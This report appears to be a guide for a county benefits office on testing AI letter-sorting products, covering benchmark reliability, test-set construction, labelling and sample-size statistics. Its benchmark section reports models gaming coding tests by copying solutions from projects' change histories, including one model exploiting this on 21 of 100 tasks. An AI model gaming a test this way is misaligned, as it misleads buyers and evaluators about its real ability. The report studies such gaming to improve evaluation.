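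The evidence that private tests change the ranking of models is weaker. In 2025, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 swapped places, as did Sonnet 4 and Gemini, but the gaps on the private set were small enough to be chance. In 2026, GPT-5.4 fell from second to fourth of the four models and Opus 4.6 rose from fourth to second. GPT-5.4 was 7.2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on public code but 3.7 points behind on private code. The margin of error on each private score is about 6 points, so Opus 4.6 may not be better on private code. But a buyer who had paid extra for GPT-5.4 because of its public lead would have seen no sign of that lead on private code.

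Some of the larger reported drops between public and private scores are misleading. Morph lists Sonnet 4 at 42.7 percent on public code and 9.1 percent on private code, a drop of about 34 points. In the first results, the drop was only 8.5 points. Scale's public score for the model later rose from 17.6 to 42.7 percent while its private score stayed the same, probably because the public test was rerun under looser limits. Scale Labs notes that it capped the cost of some runs and stopped them after 50 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result), but allowed others 250 turns and unlimited cost. About 25 of the 34 points therefore come from the difference between the two public scores. A buyer who tests products under different limits will get similarly misleading results.

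The tasks also have faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the public tasks. An automated review backed by a researcher classed 200 of the 731 as broken, and experienced engineers counted 249. Some tests checked for details the instructions never mentioned, and others passed incomplete work. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge coding models, but a separate audit, *swe bench pro is even worse*, also found 15 to 24 percent of the cases unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

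The best public score had meanwhile reached 80.3 percent. A model with that score fails about 20 percent of the tasks, fewer than either count of broken tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this. Models may also have guessed the missing details, remembered them from training or found them during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying solutions from projects' change histories.

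Morph describes how this could happen. Mini-swe-agent, the software that ran the four newest models in the table, let models search each project's full history. One user found that Opus 4.6 exploited this on 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers fixed the problem in March 2026, but Scale has not said which of its runs used the fixed version. If Scale packaged the private tasks in the same way, models could have copied answers there too, even though no developer had seen the code. The county could make a similar mistake by leaving a clerk's routing stamp on its scanned letters.

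These faults make the size of the drop uncertain. OpenAI audited only the public tasks, and the private set could contain more broken ones. Scale's two leaderboards also have no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so a company choosing between those models can't look up how they do on this private code.

### If all the scores rise together

A buyer could reasonably object that a private test is unnecessary, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in quite different subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If general ability explains most of the differences between models in mathematics, science and programming, it probably explains much of the difference in sorting letters. The county could then look up the index instead of having its clerks label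 300 letters.

SWE-bench Pro gives this argument some support. Eleven models have scores on both of Scale's leaderboards, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.74, which is fairly high given the uneven limits on the runs. Xiao and Cheng's comparison of old and newly written questions, in the previous section, gave an even higher figure. A general index is probably good enough to remove weak models from a long list.

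But a correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every product scored 15 points lower on the county's letters than on a public test, the correlation could still be perfect.

A high correlation across a wide range of models, such as Xiao and Cheng's 47, is also little help in predicting how close competitors on a shortlist will rank. Suppose public scores across a large group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each model's private score equals its public score minus a fixed amount, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between public and private scores would be about 0.95. A model with a 20-point public lead over another would almost certainly lead in private too, but one with a two-point lead would stay ahead only about 61 percent of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

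Two models with similar scores on one coding test can differ greatly on harder work of the same kind. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for six models on an older version of its test and on a new one with larger tasks and stricter marking. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both. SWE-2 was third on the old version, less than 5 points behind the leader, and last on the new one, almost 22 points behind. The new version is harder but no more private, so these results don't show whether keeping a test secret affects scores.

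Two leading models rank in opposite order on two other tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that practising engineers had written for large open-source projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 percent. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) uses private code licensed from companies. Fable 5.1 came first on that test with 38.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra came second.

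The second test has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran its eight combinations of model and software a total of 640 times, but repeating a task only shows how consistent a model is on that task. It doesn't add new kinds of work. Pigott also chose tasks that were hard for current leading models, which may have hurt some models more than others. The reversal may have nothing to do with private code. Still, a company could easily have picked a different model depending on which test it looked at. A private test may also fail to distinguish between the top candidates. Even with five runs of each task, Pigott found no statistically significant difference between GPT-6 Astra and the top scorer, Opus 5.5.

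Epoch's own work is consistent with such reversals. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for the main patterns in models' scores across many benchmarks. The largest was general ability. The second largest distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and vision, a pattern especially clear in Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same overall index score can therefore suit different buyers.

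### The product around the model

A capability index rates models, but the county would be buying a product. Besides the model, a letter-sorting tool might include software that reads scanned letters, instructions to the model, a way to look up past cases and a screen for the clerks. Two vendors can build on the same model and sell products that make different mistakes.

Coding models show the effect clearly because testers can run the same model with different software around it. According to Morph, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4 percent on SWE-bench Pro with its developer's own software and 41.0 percent with Scale's. That 15-point difference is as large as GPT-5.4's drop from public to private code. Morph also cites a comparison by a team at the Belgian research institute imec, which ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash on 64 tasks through three coding tools. The model solved 32 or 33 tasks with each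 tool, but the computing cost was $22.80 with one and $45 with each of the others, a difference that a ranking of models would not show.

The legal tools are another example. Their makers had added legal databases to general-purpose language models, and the two main products had very different error rates. A law firm could have learned this only by testing the complete products.

### Secrecy, relevance or independence

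The best evidence for the relevance of a buyer's own data comes from the second version of Epic's sepsis model. All four sites had the same vendor, researchers and definition of sepsis, but different patients and local tuning. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the alarm setting had to be 14 at one site and 37 at another. A fifth hospital could not have worked out its own setting from an average of other hospitals' results.

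The legal study supports the case for independence, since the researchers chose the questions and applied a stricter standard than the advertising did. The Workado case and the first Epic model support relevance and independence together, because outside testers changed both the test material and who reported the result. The second Epic model is a counterexample on independence, since the vendor's own figures were about right.

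We can learn little about the effect of secrecy from these three cases. Epic could not have trained its model on patients who had not yet arrived, but an honest internal test would also have used patients the model had not been trained on. The Stanford researchers' questions were new to the vendors, but without a matching set of old questions, we cannot tell whether familiarity would have helped.

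SWE-bench Pro is the only one of these studies that bears directly on secrecy. Scale ran both the public and private tests, so independence can't explain the drop. But the start-ups' code differed from the public code in more than secrecy, and it may have been harder to work with. Scale could help separate these explanations with another 858 hidden tasks it holds, which come from 12 other open-source projects and are designed to mirror the public ones. If models did much worse on those than on the public tasks, they had probably gained from exposure to the public set. If they did equally well on both and worse only on the start-ups' code, the type of code would be the likelier cause. Scale is keeping the hidden tasks for future checks of this kind and says it will not put the results on its public leaderboards.

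## Building the test set

A buyer's own test can mislead as badly as a published score if the items are unrepresentative or the answers are wrong. Suppose the county benefits office has time to prepare 500 letters. That number should depend on how small a difference between products the office needs to detect. The office still has to decide which letters to use and who determines the right answers.

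### The decision and the stream of work

The office should start by writing down the decision the test has to inform, such as "Which of these three products should we buy, or should clerks keep sorting the letters?" Because keeping the clerks is one of the options, the test must include them. The office should also write down which results would lead to which choice, before anyone has seen a score.

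Banks that buy credit scores do this formally. *Selling a Credit Score*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a charter that the bank and the vendor sign before sharing any data. The charter sets the measures, the pass marks and the existing score that the new one has to beat. According to the chapter, banks that skip this step end up renegotiating the pass marks after seeing the results.

Next, the office defines the stream of work that the product will handle. DWP's is post for which it has no automatic handling rules, roughly everything that isn't on one of its forms. The county might choose all such letters from the past 12 months, including handwritten ones and bad scans. A full year matters if some kinds of letter arrive mainly after an annual review. A clear rule also stops staff from choosing the cases they remember. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*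 used the first 1,000 consecutive chest X-rays from each of three parts of Glasgow's health service, leaving out hospital inpatients.

### Drawing the sample

A computer should draw most of the letters at random, because staff who look for "typical" letters will tend to pick clear ones. But a random draw contains few rare letters, and misfiling some of those does the most harm. The county can add more rare letters, as in this example. The shares are invented, and a real draw would differ by a few letters.

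| Type of letter | Share of the year's mail | Drawn at random | Extra letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | 30% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Change in income | 25% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Change of bank account | 20% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Appeal against a decision | 8% | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Report of a death | 2% | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Anything else | 15% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All letters | 100% | 400 | 100 | 500 |

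The extra letters distort a simple average, so the office has to weight each type by its share of real mail:

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of mail that is type $k$, and $a_k$ is the product's accuracy on that type. Suppose a product sorts half the reports of a death correctly and 95 percent of everything else. It gets 448 of the 500 letters right, or 89.6 percent, but its weighted accuracy is 94.1 percent. The office also needs the 50 percent figure, because the weighted average barely reflects it.

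*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* supports this approach. Test sets with extra cancer cases gave results statistically similar to those from a full screening population, provided the researchers collected the data strictly and reweighted the sets to realistic proportions.

The search for rare letters should not depend on any product under test. The county could list claims it closed because the claimant had died, then find the letter that first reported each death. This would also find letters that clerks had misfiled. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes a riskier method used by a London hospital trust. The trust's radiologists were short of time, so they checked the 93 scans on which the product had found a blood clot in the lung and 107 random scans from the other 4,949. To calculate results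 for the full set, the researchers assumed that none of the unchecked scans showed a clot. If 1 percent of those scans did, the product missed about 48 cases that the calculation left out.

### Removing personal data

Removing names and account numbers may not be enough, because an unusual combination of age, postcode and employer can identify someone. *Selling a Credit Score* recommends grouping these details into broad bands until at least five people share each combination.

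Letters are harder to anonymise than tables. If the office blacks out the new address in a change-of-address letter, it removes evidence that the product needs, and the black bars may reveal the category. It works better to replace names and addresses with invented ones and keep the claimant's spelling mistakes. Retyping a handwritten letter makes it easier to read, so if the product has to read scans, the county may do better to keep the originals and protect them by contract. The London trust signed a data-processing agreement with its vendor, Aidoc.

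### How banks get their answers

Banks can test a credit score they have bought by comparing its forecasts with what borrowers did in a period that the score's developers did not use to build it. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), part of a manual for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, calls this back-testing.

*Selling a Credit Score* describes how a bank builds a test set from past loan applications that are old enough for it to know who defaulted. For ordinary consumer loans, the newest are about 18 months old, which allows 12 months for borrowers to default and six for reporting and cleaning the data. The bank freezes the file and makes sure that it shows only what the bank knew on the day of each application, because later changes, such as an updated job title, could reveal the outcome.

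The bank then sends the vendor the file without the outcomes. The vendor scores every applicant and returns the scores, and the bank matches them to the defaults. It then compares the new score with its current one on the same applicants, often by AUROC, the measure researchers used for Epic's sepsis models. The chapter gives a gain of 0.02, an industry convention, as a typical pass mark. It recommends at least 50,000 applications, including 2,500 defaults. The vendor must not train on the file and must delete it afterwards.

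The outcomes never leave the bank, so the vendor cannot tune its scores to them. The FDIC manual also tells examiners to watch for banks that have relied on a vendor's industry reputation instead of doing their own thorough review.

Most language tasks have no later outcome that shows which answer was right. A borrower repays or defaults regardless of what the bank's staff expected, but nothing that happens to a letter proves that "appeal" was the right category. For a summary or a draft reply, several answers may be equally good. An office has records of how its staff handled old letters, but these record the staff's judgments, which may have been wrong.

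DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, for example, describes a tool the department built to flag online messages that suggest a claimant is at risk of harm. The department trained and tested it on more than five million messages, using flags that staff had added under the old process. But staff had flagged only messages containing certain keywords, so an urgent message without those words could be labelled non-urgent. A better tool that flagged the message would then be scored as making an error.

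### Reference answers and the scoring guide

The county therefore needs people to supply the answers. Two experienced clerks should label each letter separately, without seeing the office's original routing or any product's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The London trust used two consultant radiologists and a third in this way. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task and form their own judgments before looking at the automated analysis.

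The office should record how often the two clerks agree before the third steps in. Raw agreement can flatter them, since two people who label most letters "change of address" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers labelled 150 items twice and agreed on 88 percent, with a kappa of 0.73. That implies chance agreement of about 56 percent. If the county's clerks also agreed on 88 percent, they would disagree on 60 of the 500 letters. If most of those disagreements were over whether a letter belonged in "change in income" or "anything else", the office would need to define those categories better.

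Dividing the letters among clerks without overlap saves time but gives no measure of how often they agree. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, three radiologists each read a separate share of the written scan reports, so their agreement could not be calculated. If two clerks disagree about a letter and a third can't settle it, the office can accept both answers. Dropping such letters would make the test easier than the office's real mail.

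The scoring guide sets out what counts as correct. Many letters contain two requests, so the guide might include a rule that the more urgent one decides the category. It also needs to allow for different wordings of the same answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics question whose reference answer was √6P/18. A model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the automatic marker gave it zero. A letter-sorting product could lose marks in the same way for writing "new address" where the guide has "change of address".

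Grading longer outputs requires descriptions of good and bad work, written before the test. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six products that write notes from medical consultations, using definitions of "poor", "good" and "excellent" set in advance. For example, in tests with background noise and interruptions, a product could make a minor mistake about who was speaking and still be rated "good" if it preserved the clinical content.

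Last, the office scores its own clerks on the same items. It can compare each letter's original routing with the new reference answer, much as the London researchers scored the hospital's original reports alongside the AI product. A product that is right 94 percent of the time would add errors if the clerks were right 97 percent of the time, but remove some if they were right 88 percent of the time. The comparison is fair only if the clerks had no information that the product lacks, such as the claimant's file.

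### Real, simulated and machine-written items

Real letters are usually the best source, but an office may have too few of a rare type or no permission to use them.

| Source of items | Realism | Privacy | Risk of copying one model's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real letters | High | Names and other details need removal or legal protection | Low, though some claimants use AI to write |
| Letters written by staff | Moderate, as writers tend to leave out the mess | Few problems if the cases are invented | Low if staff write without AI |
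| Letters written by a model | Often too clear and specific | Few problems, unless the model reworks real letters | High if a bidder uses the same model |

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared machine-written questions with human ones, including real questions that people had put to two in-house assistants at a software company. The machine-written questions were generally more specific, and the systems scored higher on them. When the researchers varied how the systems searched for documents, both sets of questions ranked them in much the same order. When they varied the language model, the two rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. They compared only four or five systems at a time, but a county choosing between vendors is often choosing between language models, which is where the machine-written questions failed.

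A model can also gain an advantage on text it wrote itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English, and judge the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. The bias was smaller when an independent program did the judging, and weak and inconsistent when the original texts were in English. So the risk is greater when a county uses a model to write letters in a minority language than when it uses one to write a few extra letters in English.

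People still have to read every machine-written item. In *VeriMath* (2026), an automatic check accepted 94 percent of machine-written mathematics questions, but teachers judged only about 56 percent ready for an exam.

### Checking whether items are already online

Private letters are unlikely to be on the web, but the office should check its own website, its training materials and published appeal decisions. It can also search for distinctive phrases that contain no personal details. Some claimants may have copied a template from an advice charity. Those letters belong in the test because they are part of the mail, but the office should mark them so it can also calculate scores without them.

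A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a developer has never seen an item, since training data can include private collections. Recent records give better protection. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer added no more data, so the model can't have been trained on a letter that arrived later. The office should ask for the cutoff of the whole product, because a vendor may have trained the model further or connected it to a live web search.

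Public test items lose their value quickly. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called its own coding test increasingly contaminated 18 months after publishing it. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* tested models on 1,933 published radiology cases and added 60 from the researchers' own hospital because the models might have already seen the published ones.

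### Wrong reference answers

Careful test writers still make many mistakes. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to check CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions that expert researchers had written about the theory of solids and liquids. They found faults in 30, including wrong answers and missing assumptions. They also found faults in 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower rate for the same exam, 16 of 99 questions, but counts only wrong or physically impossible reference answers.

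Sorting letters is easier than research physics, so the county can expect fewer errors in its test set, but even a few could matter when scores are close. On the original CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 61.5 percent, GPT-5.6-Sol 61.0 and Claude Fable 5 53.5. After the physicists repaired the questions, Kimi fell from first to third, with GPT at 87.2 percent, Fable at 85.2 and Kimi at 84.2. These gaps are too small on 50 questions to show which model is best, but a buyer who picked the top scorer would have chosen Kimi before the repairs and GPT after them.

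When the reference answer for a letter is wrong, the products often all disagree with it in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the answer key, and found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school statistics exam. The county could recheck each letter for which all three products gave the same answer and the clerks gave a different one. It should also recheck some letters on which the products and clerks agree, because they can make the same mistake.

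Rechecking only one product's failures would favour that product. For Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed those they judged faulty. The model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, but its average number of correct answers fell from about 95 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the whole rise came from removing questions. Many of the removed questions were faulty, but nobody looked for faults among the questions where the model's answers had been marked correct.

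### Items that favour one product or none

A test built from the known mistakes of an office's current sorting tool is biased against that tool. Suppose the current tool and a rival each sort 90 percent of letters correctly, and their errors are unrelated. On the letters the current tool got wrong, it would score zero and the rival would score 90 percent. If the current tool does much worse on the test than in daily work, the test may have this bias.

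FICO's *Truncation Bias in Score Validations* explains a similar problem with credit scores. A bank knows the outcomes only for people it lent to, and its current score has already screened out many who would have defaulted. The data leave out those correct rejections, so the current score looks worse than it is. FICO gains from this argument because it sells scores that many banks already use, but the reasoning is sound. One remedy is to lend to a few applicants below the cutoff and record whether they repay. The county can use a cheaper remedy, drawing letters at random, because it keeps them all.

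If staff drafted some of the letters with a model that a bidder also uses, the office should compare the products separately on the model-drafted letters and the real ones. A product that leads only on the model-drafted letters may be benefiting from familiar text.

A test can also be too easy to separate the vendors. DWP reports that its letter-sorting model handled its small, mostly synthetic test set "without failure", so that test could not have shown whether another model was better. The county can check for this problem early by running a free model on its own computers, which keeps the letters in the building. If that model gets 98 percent right, the test set needs more of the letters that clerks found difficult, with the scores weighted to reflect those letters' true share of the mail.

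### The practice sample

Vendors need to see a few examples before the test, or a good product may fail because it expected a different file format or misunderstood a category. The county could give every bidder the same 24 letters, four of each type, with their reference answers and the scoring guide. These letters should come from the same year's mail but not from the 500. Letters from the same claimant or based on the same template should stay together, in either the practice sample or the test.

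A vendor may put the practice letters into its product's instructions as examples. That is fair if every bidder can do it, and the county would probably supply such examples after buying the product anyway. Hundreds of practice letters would let vendors tune their products to the county's mail, so the office should hand over that many only if it plans to have the winning product tuned before use.

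## How many test items are needed

The county's clerks had time to prepare 500 letters, but the number needed depends on what the test has to show. Twenty letters may be enough to expose a product that hardly works, while telling two good products apart can take hundreds or thousands. Showing that a product almost never misfiles a report of a death takes about 300 such reports.

### The precision of one score

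Suppose a product sorts 170 of 200 randomly drawn letters correctly, a score of 85 percent. Another draw of 200 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of items. Here it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 80 to 90 percent. If the office drew 200 letters many times over and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the product's accuracy on the whole year's mail. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many letters.

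The formula works badly for small samples and for scores near 100 percent. If the product files 57 of the county's 60 reports of a death correctly, the interval runs from 89.5 to 100.5 percent, which is impossible. If it files all 60 correctly, the interval has no width at all, as if the office could be certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests whose true answers they knew. With 100 items, intervals labelled 95 percent contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

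$$\frac{s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95 percent. For 57 out of 60 it runs from 86.3 to 98.3 percent. For 170 out of 200 it runs from 79.4 to 89.3 percent, so on the larger sample either formula will do.

The county's 500 letters include extra appeals and reports of a death, which it weights down when it calculates overall accuracy. That costs some precision. If the product is about equally accurate on every type of letter, the number of purely random letters that would be just as informative is

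$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2 / n_k}$$

where $w_k$ is again each type's share of the mail and $n_k$ is the number of letters of that type in the test. For the county's sample this comes to about 428. The loss is small, and in return the office has 60 reports of a death to look at instead of eight.

### Comparing two products

Suppose a second product scores 80 percent on 200 letters. The standard error of the gap between two separate scores is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, which is 3.8 points here. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 12.4 points. Because this interval includes zero, the office can't tell whether the first product is really better.

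That calculation treats the scores as if the products had sorted different letters. If they sorted the same ones, the office can make a paired comparison, which looks at the results letter by letter:

| | Product B right | Product B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product A right | 150 | 20 |
| Product A wrong | 10 | 20 |

On 170 letters the products were both right or both wrong, so only the other 30 separate them. The standard error becomes

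$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of letters that exactly one product got right (0.15) and $\delta$ is the gap (0.05). It falls to 2.7 points, and the interval narrows to between −0.3 and 10.3. There is also a check that needs no formula. Product A won 20 of the 30 letters, and 30 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 10 percent of the time. The evidence leans towards A, but 200 letters still don't settle it.

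The office can work out in advance how many letters would. It has to choose the smallest gap it cares about and the power it wants, meaning the chance that the test will detect a gap of that size if one exists. Miller's formula for the number of items is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, v}{\delta^2}$$

$\delta$ is the gap to detect, and $v$ is the variance of the difference between the products on a single item. The two $z$ values are 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives 80 percent power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. In a paired test $v$ is slightly less than $d$, so using $d$ slightly overestimates the number of letters needed. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 470 letters. If each vendor sorted different letters, $v$ would be 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.2875, and the office would need about 900 letters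 for each vendor. With 200 shared letters, the office would detect a real 5-point gap a little less than half the time.

Pairing helps because products tend to fail on the same difficult letters. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on 29 percent of the letters, and pairing would have no advantage. The 15 percent in the example is a reasonable guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance was usually close to $s(1-s)$, which is 0.13 at a score of 85 percent and 0.16 at 80. But those results come from tests of skills such as programming and mathematics, and sorting letters may be different. The county could estimate $d$ for its own letters by running two free models on its own computers. It would need about 310 letters if $d$ were 10 percent and about 630 if it were 20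 percent.

Very accurate products disagree on fewer letters, but the accuracy gaps that matter are also smaller. If two products are each right about 95 percent of the time and disagree on 5 percent of letters, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 980 letters. For a similar case, a 3-point gap with a variance of 1/9, Miller gets 969 questions. He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

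The county has three vendors, so it has three pairs to compare, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate among the three comparisons raises the number of letters needed to detect a 5-point gap from about 470 to about 630. The county has 500 letters, equivalent to 428 after weighting. With these it can detect a gap of about 5 points between two products named in advance, or about 6 points between any two of the three. It can compare its clerks with a product in the same way.

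A gap that could be due to chance doesn't prove that two products are equal. In the 200-letter test, product A might be 10 points better. The office could still choose B for its price if it could accept a difference that large.

### Rare serious errors

Suppose the office tests 300 reports of a death and the product misfiles none. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ items would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is

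$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 items the limit is 1.0 percent. The shortcut on the right, often called the rule of three, works well for tests with more than about 30 items. The exact interval that Bowyer and colleagues describe gives a limit of 1.2 percent because it allows for error in both directions.

| Items tested, with no errors | Error rate the result still allows |
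|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ontario tested AI products on two recordings and the Veterans Health Administration used five cases, so a product with a very high error rate could still have got a perfect result. Even if the product filed all 60 of the county's reports of a death correctly, the county could conclude only that it misfiles fewer than about 5 percent of such reports.

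The test items have to be ones on which the error could occur. Only about six of 300 random letters would be reports of a death, and getting all six right would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 39 percent. This is the main reason to add letters of rare types. To show an error rate below 1 percent, the office needs 299 reports of a death with no errors, or 473 with one error.

### Several letters from one case file

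All these figures assume that the letters are unrelated. Five letters from one claimant share the same handwriting and turns of phrase, and a product that misreads one may well misread the others. Statisticians divide the number of items by a "design effect" to allow for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items from each source. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if results within a source are no more alike than results from different sources, and 1 if all results within a source are identical.

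Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured $\rho$ on two public tests. It was about 0.74 for arithmetic problems that were variants of the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. If the county took five letters from each of 100 case files, its 500 letters would give about as much information as 436 independent letters at the lower value and 126 at the higher one. Letters copied from an advice charity's template may have a $\rho$ closer to that of the arithmetic problems.

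Treating related items as independent makes a test look far more precise than it is. When Qiu drew 100 arithmetic problems from only 10 templates, the ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true value about half the time. Going from 5 to 10 variants per template would reduce the standard error by only about 2 percent. The county's simplest remedy is to take one letter per claimant.

The effect may be smaller when the office compares two products. If neither product can read a claimant's handwriting, that claimant's letters don't affect the gap between their scores. The size of the effect depends on whether one product consistently does better than the other on letters from the same file. The office can calculate this from its results if it records which file each letter came from.

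### Running each letter more than once

Many products built on language models can give different answers to the same letter on different runs. This adds a second source of chance to the choice of letters. If the office runs each letter $K$ times and averages the results, the variance in the formula for the number of items becomes

$$v = v_{\text{items}} + \frac{v_{\text{runs}}}{K}$$

Suppose 0.06 of the 0.15 in the county's example comes from the choice of letters and 0.09 from variation between runs. Running each letter three times would reduce $v$ to 0.09 and the number of letters needed to detect a 5-point gap from about 470 to about 280. More runs per letter would reduce that number further, but not below about 190.

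The split in this example is invented, but Wang found that when comparing two language models, variation between runs was usually larger than variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a paired comparison could detect a gap of about 8 points with one run and 2 to 4 points with many. But on another programming test, the choice of questions mattered more once Wang lowered the models' temperature, the setting that controls how much their answers vary.

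Extra runs suit the county because a computer can check a category automatically, whereas each new letter takes up two clerks' time. They save less work for summaries or draft replies, since someone has to mark every output. They add nothing if a product always gives the same answer to the same letter, which the county can check by running 50 letters twice.

The office should average the scores from the repeated runs. Taking the majority answer would measure a different product, unless the vendor also runs every letter several times in actual use. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, because it can change the model's accuracy.

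As with the ten tasks in Real-SWE, repeated runs can't substitute for a larger set of items. A vendor's score of "94 percent, plus or minus 0.3" from ten runs of the same test leaves out the uncertainty about how the product would do on other letters.

### Why the winner's score is probably too high

Picking the top scorer among several products inflates its score through luck, just as publishing the best of many versions does. If the products are in fact equally good, the average excess over the winner's true accuracy is roughly

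$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $c_k$ depends on the number of products: 0.85 for three and 1.27 for six. With six products on 200 letters, disagreeing on 15 percent of them, the winner's score is about 2.5 points too high on average. With three products on 500 letters, the excess is about 1 point.

Real results show the same effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks into two halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored the top model on the other, repeating this 200 times for each benchmark. The top model's scores on the two halves typically differed by about 2.4 points. They estimate that luck adds 0.1 to 3.9 points to the top scores on the full benchmarks, with the largest estimate for a test of only 50 tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate is 0.9 points. The record on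 that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this inflation, because it comes from chance and not from tuning. The top scorer is still the best choice if nothing else separates the products. But the county shouldn't use the winning score as the expected accuracy in its budget or contract.

To get a fair figure, the office can draw another 200 letters at the start, label them in the same way and lock them away. Once it has chosen a winner, it runs that product on the reserved letters. Because these letters played no part in the choice, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and the result is accurate to about 5 points either way. If the office instead runs two finalists on the reserved letters and picks the higher scorer, that score is again inflated, by about 1 point.

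The reserve should be extra letters if the clerks can manage it, because taking 150 from the original 500 would raise the smallest gap the main comparison could detect from about 5 points to just over 6. Xu and colleagues also offer a statistical correction that needs no extra items. It repeatedly resamples the results to measure how much the winner's score depends on the sample. In their split-half test it reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7, but they warn that it can overcorrect when the real gaps are about as large as the noise.

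### Methods that promise to save items

Pairing is the easiest way for a small buyer to reduce the number of test items needed, since it takes only a spreadsheet with one row per letter and one column per product. Another of Miller's methods scores a product by the probability its model assigns to the right answer. If a product gives the right category a probability of 0.7, it scores 0.7 instead of 1 or 0, which removes the variation between runs. In Miller's example, this cuts the variance of a score by two-thirds. But the vendor has to reveal the probabilities, and the method doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer.

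Other methods use results from models that testers have already run. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated models' scores on the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU from 100 of them, with an average error of about 2 points. They chose the 100 using the results of about 300 earlier models on the full test. Those results showed which questions were hard and which ones models tended to get right or wrong together.

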